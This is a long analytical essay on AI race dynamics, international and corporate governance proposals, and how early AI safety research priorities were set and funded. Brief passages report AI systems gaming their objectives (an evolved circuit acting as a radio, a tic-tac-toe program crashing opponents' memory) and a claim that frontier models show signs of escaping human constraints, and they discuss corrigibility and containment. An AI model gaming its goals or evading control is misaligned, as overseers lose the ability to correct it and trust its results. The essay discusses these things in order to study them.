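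### Models and experiments since 2025

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest. It argues that the dangers are greater than advocates of racing assume, that the benefits of winning may be smaller, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race as well. The paper therefore disputes the common description of the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best for each country whatever the other does.

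*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) formalises a similar idea. Two countries can each race or agree to a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures much the same thing as enmity. The paper assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a country that races.

A simplified example shows how self-interest could favour a moratorium. Suppose that two countries are equally advanced, that any race brings a 15% risk of disaster, and that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Let winning be worth 1, second place 1 − W, and disaster 0. If both hold back, each can expect 1 − 0.5W. Racing alone is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.2W), which is higher only if W is above about 0.45. A country that would find second place fairly acceptable should therefore prefer a joint moratorium. But if its rival is racing anyway, the risk of disaster already exists, and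 racing too restores its chance of winning to 50%. Two countries could both want to stop and still race because neither trusts the other. They would then need reassurance and a way to check on each other more than punishments.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a proposal that Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in September 2026 to slow the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In its model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. In the cooperative pattern, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a certain distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

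In that game, both cooperation and racing are possible. Faster progress in safety does not rule out racing, even if safety advances almost as quickly as the firms can. This counts against the hope that better technical research will solve the political problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two other results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which supports the 2013 conclusion about the number of teams. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a deliberate slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 advice that ignorance is safer. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make agreements, so they use information only to decide how far to cut safety. Firms that are trying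 to slow down together need to see whether their rivals are keeping to the arrangement, so ignorance is a poor aim for anyone who wants an agreement.

Most of this is theory, and modelers can easily choose assumptions that produce the answer they want. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Pairs of participants played companies that repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which later gave the game to AI models, two safe companies earned 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But each unsafe choice increased the chance that the company would lose everything at the end, including any prize for winning.

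Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, which makes the threat from the second team in the 2013 model more believable. Fernández Domingos and Han had also predicted different behaviour in higher-risk and lower-risk races, but the data did not support this, and participants' general attitude to risk did not explain their choices either. This suggests that warnings about danger may do little to restrain a developer who is losing, although failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. The experiment is limited as evidence about catastrophes because an unsafe company risked only its own earnings, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model harms everyone.

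### Early collaboration and the common good principle

Bostrom's remedy in chapter 14 is collaboration. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 28*, he expects it to bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety and a fairer distribution of the benefits. He thinks agreeing on shares may be easier than expected, because most people would rather have half of an enormous fortune for certain than toss a coin for all of it. He adds that this preference may weaken if wealth can buy a much longer life, since people might then always have a use for more.

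He wants collaboration to start early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it. The race model makes this argument more precise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2013 paper, gives each team's expected payoff before the teams know who is ahead:

E[payoff] = (1/n) × E[safety] + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × E[safety]

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, average safety is 58% and each team's expected payoff is about 0.29. If both could commit to full safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5, so both should sign an agreement to do so. But that agreement can become impossible once one team is known to be ahead. With an enmity of 1, the trailing team gets nothing from the leader's success, however safe it is, and has no reason to help make that success safer.

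Negotiating early is difficult because few people yet think the matter important enough. Bostrom suggests starting by promoting what he calls the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company can endorse this principle long before it has any benefits to share.

Brundage thought the principle worthy but was not sure how much it added, because people had long called for values to guide the design and governance of technology. He also complained that Bostrom did not explain how to achieve collaboration in a competitive market, for example how to get AI companies to invest in one another. A reader of *Superintelligence 28* argued that once a party gains an advantage, it is unlikely to share with its competitors, whatever it said before. The principle seems too vague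 to bind anyone. Almost any AI company could claim to follow it while racing, by arguing that humanity will benefit most if the most responsible company wins.

Bostrom also considers a joint international project, which might need almost complete isolation from the outside world to keep its work secret. Brundage replied that such secrecy makes sense only if AI can improve very quickly, rather than through long, difficult work. A software developer in the reading group thought an international team would produce badly designed software and finish it late. He proposed that a small team in one place write the system while outside teams study it and get some reward for finding flaws. This seems better, since other countries would know enough to check the system without having to agree on every line of it.

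### Treaties and outside bodies

Dafoe looks for political arrangements that could prevent a race or end one already under way. He lists norms, agreements, treaties and institutions, from least to most formal. Norms can arise without anyone signing anything, but they tend to be crude. A treaty can define exactly what counts as a violation, but negotiating one takes more cooperation. An institution can also settle unclear cases and check compliance. He observes that countries often start with norms, then a few of them make weak treaties, and institutions come last.

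Dafoe also conjectured six conditions under which countries are likely to cooperate on transformative AI. He thought AI met the last four poorly, though new technology might make verification and protection against cheating easier.

| Cooperation is more likely if | Dafoe's judgement in 2018 | The United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in it | Good if they come to fear an unrestricted race | More official concern, but American reluctance to accept limits |
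| They otherwise trust each other | Better than in other arms races | Friendly summits, and new restrictions on chips |
| They agree on what compliance means | Poor | Agreement on talks and warnings, none on limits |
| They can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Poor | Each side reports its own incidents |
| Being cheated would do little harm | Poor | A large American lead in computing power, a smaller one in models |
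| They have little other incentive to cheat | Poor | Both want to lead in AI |

An outside body could help with several of these conditions, and Dafoe describes four models of increasing strength. Suppose that countries agree not to train a certain kind of dangerous system, and a company trains one anyway. Under the first model, an international safety agency would only have set the standard, so that everyone could agree that the company had broken it. Under the second, which resembles the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body would also investigate, rule that a violation had occurred and authorise countries to impose sanctions. Under the third, the body could enforce the rule itself. Under the fourth, the body would control the dangerous technology and be the only organisation allowed to develop it, so the company would not have had the chance to train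 the system.

Dafoe considers the first model feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The fourth has a discouraging precedent in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, which proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The great powers did not agree to it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty succeeded, but it left the superpowers' weapons in their own hands and limited their defences.

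AI would probably be harder to control this way than uranium, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Large stocks of advanced chips are more practical to control because they are expensive and hard to hide. But a body strong enough to control all of them could become totalitarian. Weaker arrangements avoid this danger but rely on powerful countries to punish one another, and those countries may be unwilling to do so when they disagree about much else.

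### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposed a less centralised arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people and institutions worldwide could buy shares in them. He adds stronger corporate governance and legal protections so that foreign shareholders could trust that nobody would seize their stakes once they became valuable. He admits that the model is very imperfect but considers it more practical than an international laboratory or a state project like the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI is near, because it relies on existing companies and laws.

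The proposal partly answers Brundage's question about cross-investment. In the race model, a shareholding reduces enmity, because a team that owns part of its rival also profits from the rival's success. If the second team would get 40% of the value of a safe win by the leader, its enmity falls from 1 to 0.6. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.5.

But shares reduce enmity only to the extent that it is about money. A government that fears its rival's military power will hardly feel safer because its citizens receive dividends. Wealthier people would also own more of the shares. In September 2026, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $20 billion. Most of the world's people could buy only a tiny share or none, so the arrangement falls well short of the common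 good principle unless governments or foundations buy shares for them.

Outside shareholders may also want faster growth. Basu reports that OpenAI decided to delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that its leaders saw some tension between selling shares and making safe decisions. Bostrom relies on regulation and better corporate governance to deal with this pressure, so his proposal still depends on a government willing to restrain its own companies.

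### State control in practice

Dafoe thought governments might close AI research and treat it as a matter of national security once they saw its military or economic importance. The American government now recognizes that importance but has left control with the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

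The accord mentions possible future laws, but until those exist, it is weak protection against a race. If a company believes that a rival is cutting corners, a moral promise gives it little reason to hold back. Outside evaluators could help more, because they could assure each company that the others were keeping their word. They would need real access, and their findings would need to have consequences.

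The American government has intervened more forcefully in exports. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the November summit between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. These restrictions follow Dafoe's reasoning that a leader should stop its capabilities from spreading. They may also help explain the gap in computing power between the two countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. It noted that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

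According to the race model, such a lead should allow American developers to be more careful, but there are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, the comparison is between two sites, and the best openly released Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones, so the gap in capabilities is much smaller. Second, and more importantly, the model is about the lead over the closest rival. Each leading American company's closest rival is another American company, and the gap between them is a few months at most, which chip restrictions do not widen.

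### What the United States and China have agreed

Chinese official writing on the danger has become strikingly direct. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay expresses the kind of shared fear that Dafoe's first condition requires, although it is not policy, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to slow down.

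The two governments took their first steps at a summit in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, but they mean the same thing. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to replace it, so the American phrase does not imply that the talks are about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

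In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. American policy then seemed to waver. On 2 October The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but in November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was again promoting the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

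When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, but does not explain what they would be. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

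On Dafoe's scale, these are norms and loose agreements. An exchange of testing methods could grow into the common standards of his first model, but neither government has proposed a body that could inspect or punish anyone. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not change the incentive to be first. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Even such a commitment would fail unless each government could hold its own companies to it.

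## How were the priorities chosen, and who paid for the work?

One to three people wrote each agenda, with comments from colleagues. None of the three lists came from a survey of experts, though some later agendas did. A few private donors paid for much of the early work on the questions in the three agendas, and they influenced which questions researchers took up first.

Bostrom had the most freedom to choose his priorities. In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for a few people to work at FHI for three years. According to Ough, the institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and turned towards AI in the early 2010s as machine learning improved. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, said its researchers would usually find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible,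 attract bright people to it, and move on once the field was established. They didn't have to teach, and felt less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. This freedom helped Bostrom take up a subject that few academics would work on, but it also removed some of the usual checks on whether a topic deserves so much attention.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The 2015 agenda grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, the route to human-level AI, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organising committee of 11 included three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors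 also came, along with several researchers from FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in the session on an intelligence explosion.

The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing a participant's remarks without permission. They didn't make the conference public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. Secrecy probably helped researchers speak frankly about a subject that many of their colleagues found embarrassing, but it also means that outsiders cannot check how the discussions shaped the priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the conference's only funder.

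Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the first version of the agenda with major input from János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who had both helped organise the conference. In the January draft, Russell and colleagues thank 17 other people by name for comments, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Horvitz of Microsoft.

Within days, on 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for research, most of it for technical work on AI. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) gives 22 January as the date the call for proposals opened. The draft is dated the next day, so applicants were already using the priorities while the authors were still revising them.

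Russell and colleagues made few changes before the article came out in December. They kept the main headings and cut some technical suggestions, such as using networks of related concepts to reason about moral cases. They added a question about whether oppressors and terrorists would favour autonomous weapons, another about how AI policies might come into force, and the reply to the "anti-AI" charge. Thousands of signatures and hundreds of grant applications arrived in the meantime, but the list hardly changed, perhaps because Russell and colleagues had only ever offered it as a set of examples.

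The open letter commits its signatories to little beyond recommending more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial. It mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction, so it could win support from people who disagreed sharply about the long-term danger, such as Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. This broad support mattered for funding. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk explains that he gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important.

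The call for proposals was more specific than the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gives priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable than it was then. It also gives priority to work on near-term problems if that work is likely to be an important first step towards long-term solutions. A researcher who signed the letter because she worried about faulty medical software may not have realised she was helping to raise money for a programme with this emphasis.

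Reviewers rated proposals by their expected benefit per dollar, multiplying the likelihood of success by its importance. They could therefore accept a project that was unlikely to succeed if success would matter enough. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 would do as well on this criterion as one certain to produce a result worth 10. The institute also wanted to fund work that nobody else would. It warned that projects well suited to its grants would generally be poorly suited to funding from a government agency or a company's research budget, and vice versa.

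### Which priorities got the money?

About 300 researchers requested a total of $105 million, and the Future of Life Institute funded 37 projects, about one for every eight applicants. The individual grants add up to $6.7 million, roughly 6% of the amount requested, though the institute gives the total as $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

The table compares the split that the institute roughly expected with the split that results from sorting the grants by title.

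| Topic | Expected share | Actual share | Number of grants | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% | 25 | $342,727 to Russell, for value alignment |
| Policy and forecasting | 20% | 26% | 4 | $1,500,000 to Bostrom, for a research centre |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% | 4 | $136,918 to Heather Roff, for autonomous weapons |
| Education and conferences | 15% | 7% | 4 | $180,000 to Wendell Wallach, for control of autonomous machines |

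Some grants fit more than one row. Conitzer and the computer scientist Daniel Weld each received $200,000 to build ethical reasoning into AI systems. Counting both projects as ethics would raise the third row to 13% and lower computer science to 54%, fairly close to the plan.

Little of the money went to questions about jobs, however the grants are sorted. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had put these questions first in their agenda, but only a project on the transition to an AI economy and a conference on the future of work clearly addressed them. The two received about $145,000, or 2% of the total. No grant had privacy in its title, although the call had named it as a topic. Among the four technical headings, security had one obvious project, worth about $99,000, and formal verification had three, worth about 5% of the total. Three projects on how machines could learn what people value, led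 by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, received more than 9%.

These gaps don't prove that the reviewers cared little about jobs or privacy. The institute had said it would adjust the split to the number and quality of applications, and perhaps few good economists applied. It kept the rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't check.

In hindsight, the most serious gap was probably deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Only one project mentioned a deep network in its title, a $121,642 project on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy noticed at the time that deep learning was somewhat under-represented, and suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. The organisers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between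 the two rounds. If this explanation is right, the way the programme awarded grants limited its coverage of deep learning, even though several prominent researchers in the field had signed the letter.

### What Open Philanthropy added

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of the money available for the first round. It had made AI a priority in March 2015 and wanted the field's first formal call for proposals to go well. In particular, it didn't want good academics to leave discouraged after a rejection.

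Open Philanthropy's grant also made it easier to support short projects. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, which the institute had to spend in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years. If the institute had spent $500,000 of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects, it would have had only $1.5 million of work to fund in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's staff helped redesign the budgets of about ten other projects.

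Open Philanthropy also took part in the selection. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, probably because of his support, and four received grants.

In a review about a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the cut-off before it contributed. Six of these seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Across the programme, Dewey picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow and nine more that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to fund itself. He and his colleagues were less impressed by the six projects on policy and strategy, and doubted that they would have funded any of them directly.

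The programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by then, according to the Future of Life Institute. These counts measure activity and are weak evidence of progress on safety. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as relevant to safety and carry on as before. Open Philanthropy's review was not independent, because Dewey had helped write the agenda and run the call for proposals before becoming its programme officer for AI risk. The reviewers stressed that they had little confidence in their ratings because they had not examined the projects in depth.

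### How Dafoe tells people to choose

Some of the same people were involved in Dafoe's agenda, although it did not come with a call for proposals. Dafoe wrote most of the text, with substantial help on several parts from others, mostly in his own group. He especially thanks 13 people, including Bostrom, Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and names Tallinn in a longer list of people whose comments and work had helped. Open Philanthropy became the biggest donor to FHI, which housed Dafoe's group. So people who could fund research on AI governance had commented on the list of questions before anyone applied to them for money.

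Although Dafoe does not rank questions for the whole field, he gives hints, such as introducing international security as potentially the most important part of AI politics. For individual researchers, he names five things to consider:

- **Importance.** A question matters more if it could reveal a crucial consideration or inform an urgent policy decision.
- **Tractability.** Progress is more likely if the researcher has a well-defined strategy, can study the question in isolation, or can reduce it to facts that somebody could establish.
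- **Neglectedness.** People tend to neglect questions that don't serve anyone's profit or power, or that fall outside the traditional academic fields.
- **Comparative advantage.** Researchers should favour questions that suit their expertise better than other people's.
- **Interest.** They should also favour questions that they find especially interesting.

The first three considerations are popular in effective altruism, and they resemble the criteria in the 2015 call. Tractability is also close to what Bostrom called elasticity. One can combine the three in a simple formula:

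value of one more researcher = importance × tractability ÷ researchers already at work

Importance here means the value of answering the question completely. Tractability is the share of the answer that doubling the work so far would produce. Dividing by the number of researchers accounts for neglectedness, since one more person adds 10% to a field of ten but only 2% to a field of fifty.

Dafoe asks whether outsiders could observe that an AI system is safe, which countries would need to do to verify an agreement without intrusive inspections. He also asks how countries will respond to large increases in inequality and unemployment. All the numbers in the table are invented.

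| | Can outsiders observe safety? | How will countries respond to inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 100 | 40 |
| Tractability | 5% | 20% |
| Researchers already at work | 10 | 50 |
| Value of one more researcher | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The safety question comes out about three times as valuable. But its tractability is the least reliable estimate in the table, because nobody knows in advance whether a good method of observation exists. If doubling the work would provide 1% of the answer instead of 5%, the value falls to 0.10 and the ranking reverses. The two questions are equal at 1.6%. A 20% error in the safety question's importance would not change the ranking, so it would be more useful to spend a few months on a pilot study to see whether any progress is possible than to refine that number first.

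The ranking also depends on who would do the work and how many others act on it. An economist who would be four times as productive on inequality as the average researcher would contribute 0.64 there, more than the 0.50 an average researcher would add on safety. If 20 people followed the table into safety, the next person would add only about 0.17, almost the same as on inequality. This is a good reason for Dafoe not to publish a single ranking, since it would soon be out of date if everyone acted on it.

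Dafoe's considerations can conflict. A question that might reveal a crucial consideration is often too vague to study in isolation, so it is important but not very tractable. Dafoe does not say how to weigh importance against tractability. He ends with a much simpler rule of thumb, advising researchers to start with whatever question most grabs them and work furiously on it. That may keep them motivated, but it could leave nobody working on important, tedious questions.

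### What the funders found difficult

Carrick Flynn, who worked with Dafoe, argued in 2017 that many of the questions were hard to hand out because they were still too vague. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he wrote that the field first needed "disentanglement" research, which turns a vague problem into clearer questions that other people can take up. For example, "How can rival countries trust each other about AI?" is too broad to study as it stands. Someone has to separate the technical question of what an inspector could observe from the political question of what governments would allow an inspector to see. Until then, nobody can estimate how tractable the problem is. Flynn thought the shortage of people who could do this work was holding up the rest of the field.

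Funders faced the same difficulty. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained Open Philanthropy's choice of AI in terms of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, in Open Philanthropy's strict sense, within 20 years. A chance of that size is enough to make the subject important even if transformative AI probably won't arrive in that time, but it doesn't help a funder decide between two grants.

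Muehlhauser faced that decision for AI governance, and reported in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that it was very hard to find intermediate goals that would clearly make a good outcome more likely. For instance, helping the leading developer extend its lead might give it more time to work on safety, or might provoke its rivals to hurry. A funder who is unsure whether success would be good has a more basic problem than low tractability, because the formula above assumes that an answer, once found, will do some good. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for research to clarify the strategic questions and for training people who might later be useful. These are essentially Bostrom's two aims of strategic analysis and capacity-building, though Open Philanthropy arrived at them through grantmaking.

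### A narrow network

Critics object that so few people made these choices. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an overlapping community built on ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority) and the study of existential risk. In their view, its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Newcomers learn which problems matter from the same people who recruit, fund and assess them.

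Tallinn helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, he also funded FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All four organisations sent people to Puerto Rico, and three of them received some of the grants that followed. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the largest grant as £1 million for FHI and its Cambridge counterpart. Russell and five people who had commented on the draft led projects that received 18% of the money. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organisations within effective altruism, and thought the recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway.

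At least 14 of the 37 winners had attended the conference, and they received 53% of the money. Much of that was Bostrom's grant, and the other 13 received 40% of the remaining money. Attendees also had a higher success rate than other applicants. Even if all 79 attendees had applied, at least 18% of them would have won, compared with at most about 10% of other applicants. If fewer attendees applied, the difference was larger.

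This is not enough to show favouritism. People who care enough about a subject to attend a conference on it will often write better proposals, and some of these attendees were leaders in their field. The Future of Life Institute used 16 reviewers and promised that outside experts would assess proposals confidentially. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or existing safety researchers. Its opinion carries some weight because its staff saw the rejected proposals and attended the final meeting, but one of its advisers was on the panel. Open Philanthropy also reported that some applicants were worried about who was on the panel.

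Defenders can also say that every new field starts with a small group, and that the call existed because conventional funders were not paying for such work. If Tallinn and Musk had waited for a more representative group of donors, many of the projects would probably not have happened. Bostrom's case for solving the control problem early should also be judged on its merits, regardless of who paid his salary.

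The criticism is more convincing as a warning about blind spots. Funders and researchers who share the same assumptions can judge carefully and still overlook the same things. The scarcity of grants on jobs and privacy fits this explanation, because a community concerned mainly with extreme future risks would tend to rate both lower. Blind spots do not explain the treatment of deep learning well, since the conference included several people who were building such systems. A narrow network can correct for its blind spots only if it hears from people outside it. An unranked list like Dafoe's helps a little by leaving room for other priorities, but questions that the main donors would not choose still need funding from someone else.

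### Funding since 2025

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. This was roughly six times the total for the first round in 2015, but less than half of what applicants requested in that round.

Governments and companies have also become funders. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. A government can draw on advisers and taxpayers far outside effective altruism, so its involvement partly answers the complaint about a narrow network. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for safety research on their own models. Their staff can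 study unreleased systems that outside researchers need permission to access, but company funding raises a different concern because the companies can decide which results to publish.

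## How do the three framings of the problem differ?

Bostrom mainly feared a single superintelligent agent with the wrong goals. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were concerned with any AI system that does not do what people want. Dafoe accepted both concerns and added a third, that many actors under pressure from one another could cause a disaster none of them wanted.

| | Bostrom, 2014 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Dafoe, 2018 |
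|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | One superintelligent agent with the wrong goals | AI systems that do not do what people want | Developers and governments that push one another into risky choices |
| Who must act | Strategic thinkers, donors and the projects closest to superintelligence | AI researchers, with help from other fields | Governments, AI companies and international bodies, with advice from researchers |
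| Success | People solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence | AI reliably does what people want and benefits society | Good institutions guide the world safely through the transition to advanced AI |
| Speed of change | Quite likely sudden | No forecast | Gradual or sudden |
| Disciplines | Philosophy, mathematics and computer science | Mainly computer science, with economics, law and philosophy | Mainly political science and economics, with history, psychology, ethics and AI |

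The table exaggerates the differences a little. Bostrom spends most of his book on superintelligence itself, but according to *Superintelligence 29*, he ends it by comparing humanity to a large group of children holding triggers to a powerful bomb. The number of children is part of the danger, because if one puts the trigger down, the others can still set off the bomb.

The three framings differ most in their standards of success. Suppose a company builds a lie detector that is almost never wrong. It would meet the 2015 agenda's standard of validity, although Russell and colleagues would separately ask how it affects privacy. For Dafoe, its accuracy could make things worse. He lists lie detection first among the technologies that could make totalitarianism robust, since a dictator could use it to find disloyal officers before they act.

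Expectations about speed also affect which questions are worth studying. Dafoe considers domestic politics, including inequality and public opinion, generally less relevant if AGI arrives within ten years. If it takes fifty, domestic politics may determine which governments are in power when it arrives. He also draws on the widest range of disciplines, including neuroscience for forecasting AI and the study of religion for learning what people value.

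### A laboratory with 6 to 24 months

Dafoe introduces AI governance with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. Neither earlier text discusses this case, but their general arguments suggest what their authors would advise.

Bostrom would probably first ask whether AI research is one of these capabilities, because a system that can improve itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one. If it is, the laboratory has to solve the control problem before the push succeeds, and nearly everything else can wait. He would also want people to look for crucial considerations, such as whether the world would be safer if a more cautious developer got there first. He wanted to build capacity for this kind of moment, so that donors and researchers could drop their current projects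 and respond. If a laboratory had not built that capacity, 24 months would be very little time to form a network of people who trust one another.

Russell and colleagues would have the laboratory's engineers work out what the system should do, whether the concepts it has learned hold up in new situations, and whether people could still correct it. They suggest secure test-beds for systems at several levels of capability. If nobody finds a general way to contain a dangerous system, they think designing a system and its container together may work better, because each can make up for the other's weaknesses. They say almost nothing about what the laboratory should tell its rivals or its government.

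Dafoe would ask who else could make the same push and what they would do if they heard about it. He suggests the right arrangements might include protection for whistleblowers, a say for AI scientists in major decisions, and explicit negotiations over the system's goals. He also asks whether developers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, a rival government might check that a cyber-defence system had no instructions to attack its power grid, while the system's methods for finding weaknesses stayed secret. Separating the two would make an agreement much easier, but only engineers can find out whether it is possible.

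The advice conflicts over time and secrecy. Suppose the push takes 18 months, thorough testing takes another 12, and the nearest rival is six months behind. If the laboratory does all the testing, it launches after 30 months. The rival finishes its own push after 24 months, so it can launch first by testing for less than six. To prevent this, the laboratory could propose that both test for a year, but doing so would reveal that the push is worth making. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him about atomic bombs, and Dafoe asks whether a similar letter about AI could start a race. Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin before anyone knew who was ahead, but in this scenario it is too late for that.

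The framings also conflict over obedience. Russell and colleagues want a corrigible system, one that accepts correction from the people in charge of it. Dafoe also asks who those people are. If the laboratory's leaders wanted to use superhuman persuasion to take over the government, a perfectly corrigible system would help them do it. That is a good reason to decide who may give the orders before the system exists, though not a reason to build disobedient systems, which could be dangerous to everyone.

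How much of this the laboratory can do depends on whether it has closer to 6 or 24 months. In six months it could test the system and change its own rules, but it could hardly help negotiate a treaty. In two years it would have a reasonable chance of involving its government and perhaps its closest rivals.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Dafoe thought that most early work on AI safety framed the problem as accident risk, the risk that a particular, deliberately built AI system produces results nobody wanted. Some accidents happen because a system is "too dumb". Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements. Others happen because a system is "too clever". When researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would generate an oscillating signal, the winning circuit instead worked as a radio that picked up signals from nearby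 computers. A tic-tac-toe program learned to win by making its opponents run out of memory.

He contrasted this with systemic risk, which emerges from a system of competing and cooperating agents. The harm may be a traditional one, such as nuclear war, which better sensors could make more likely.

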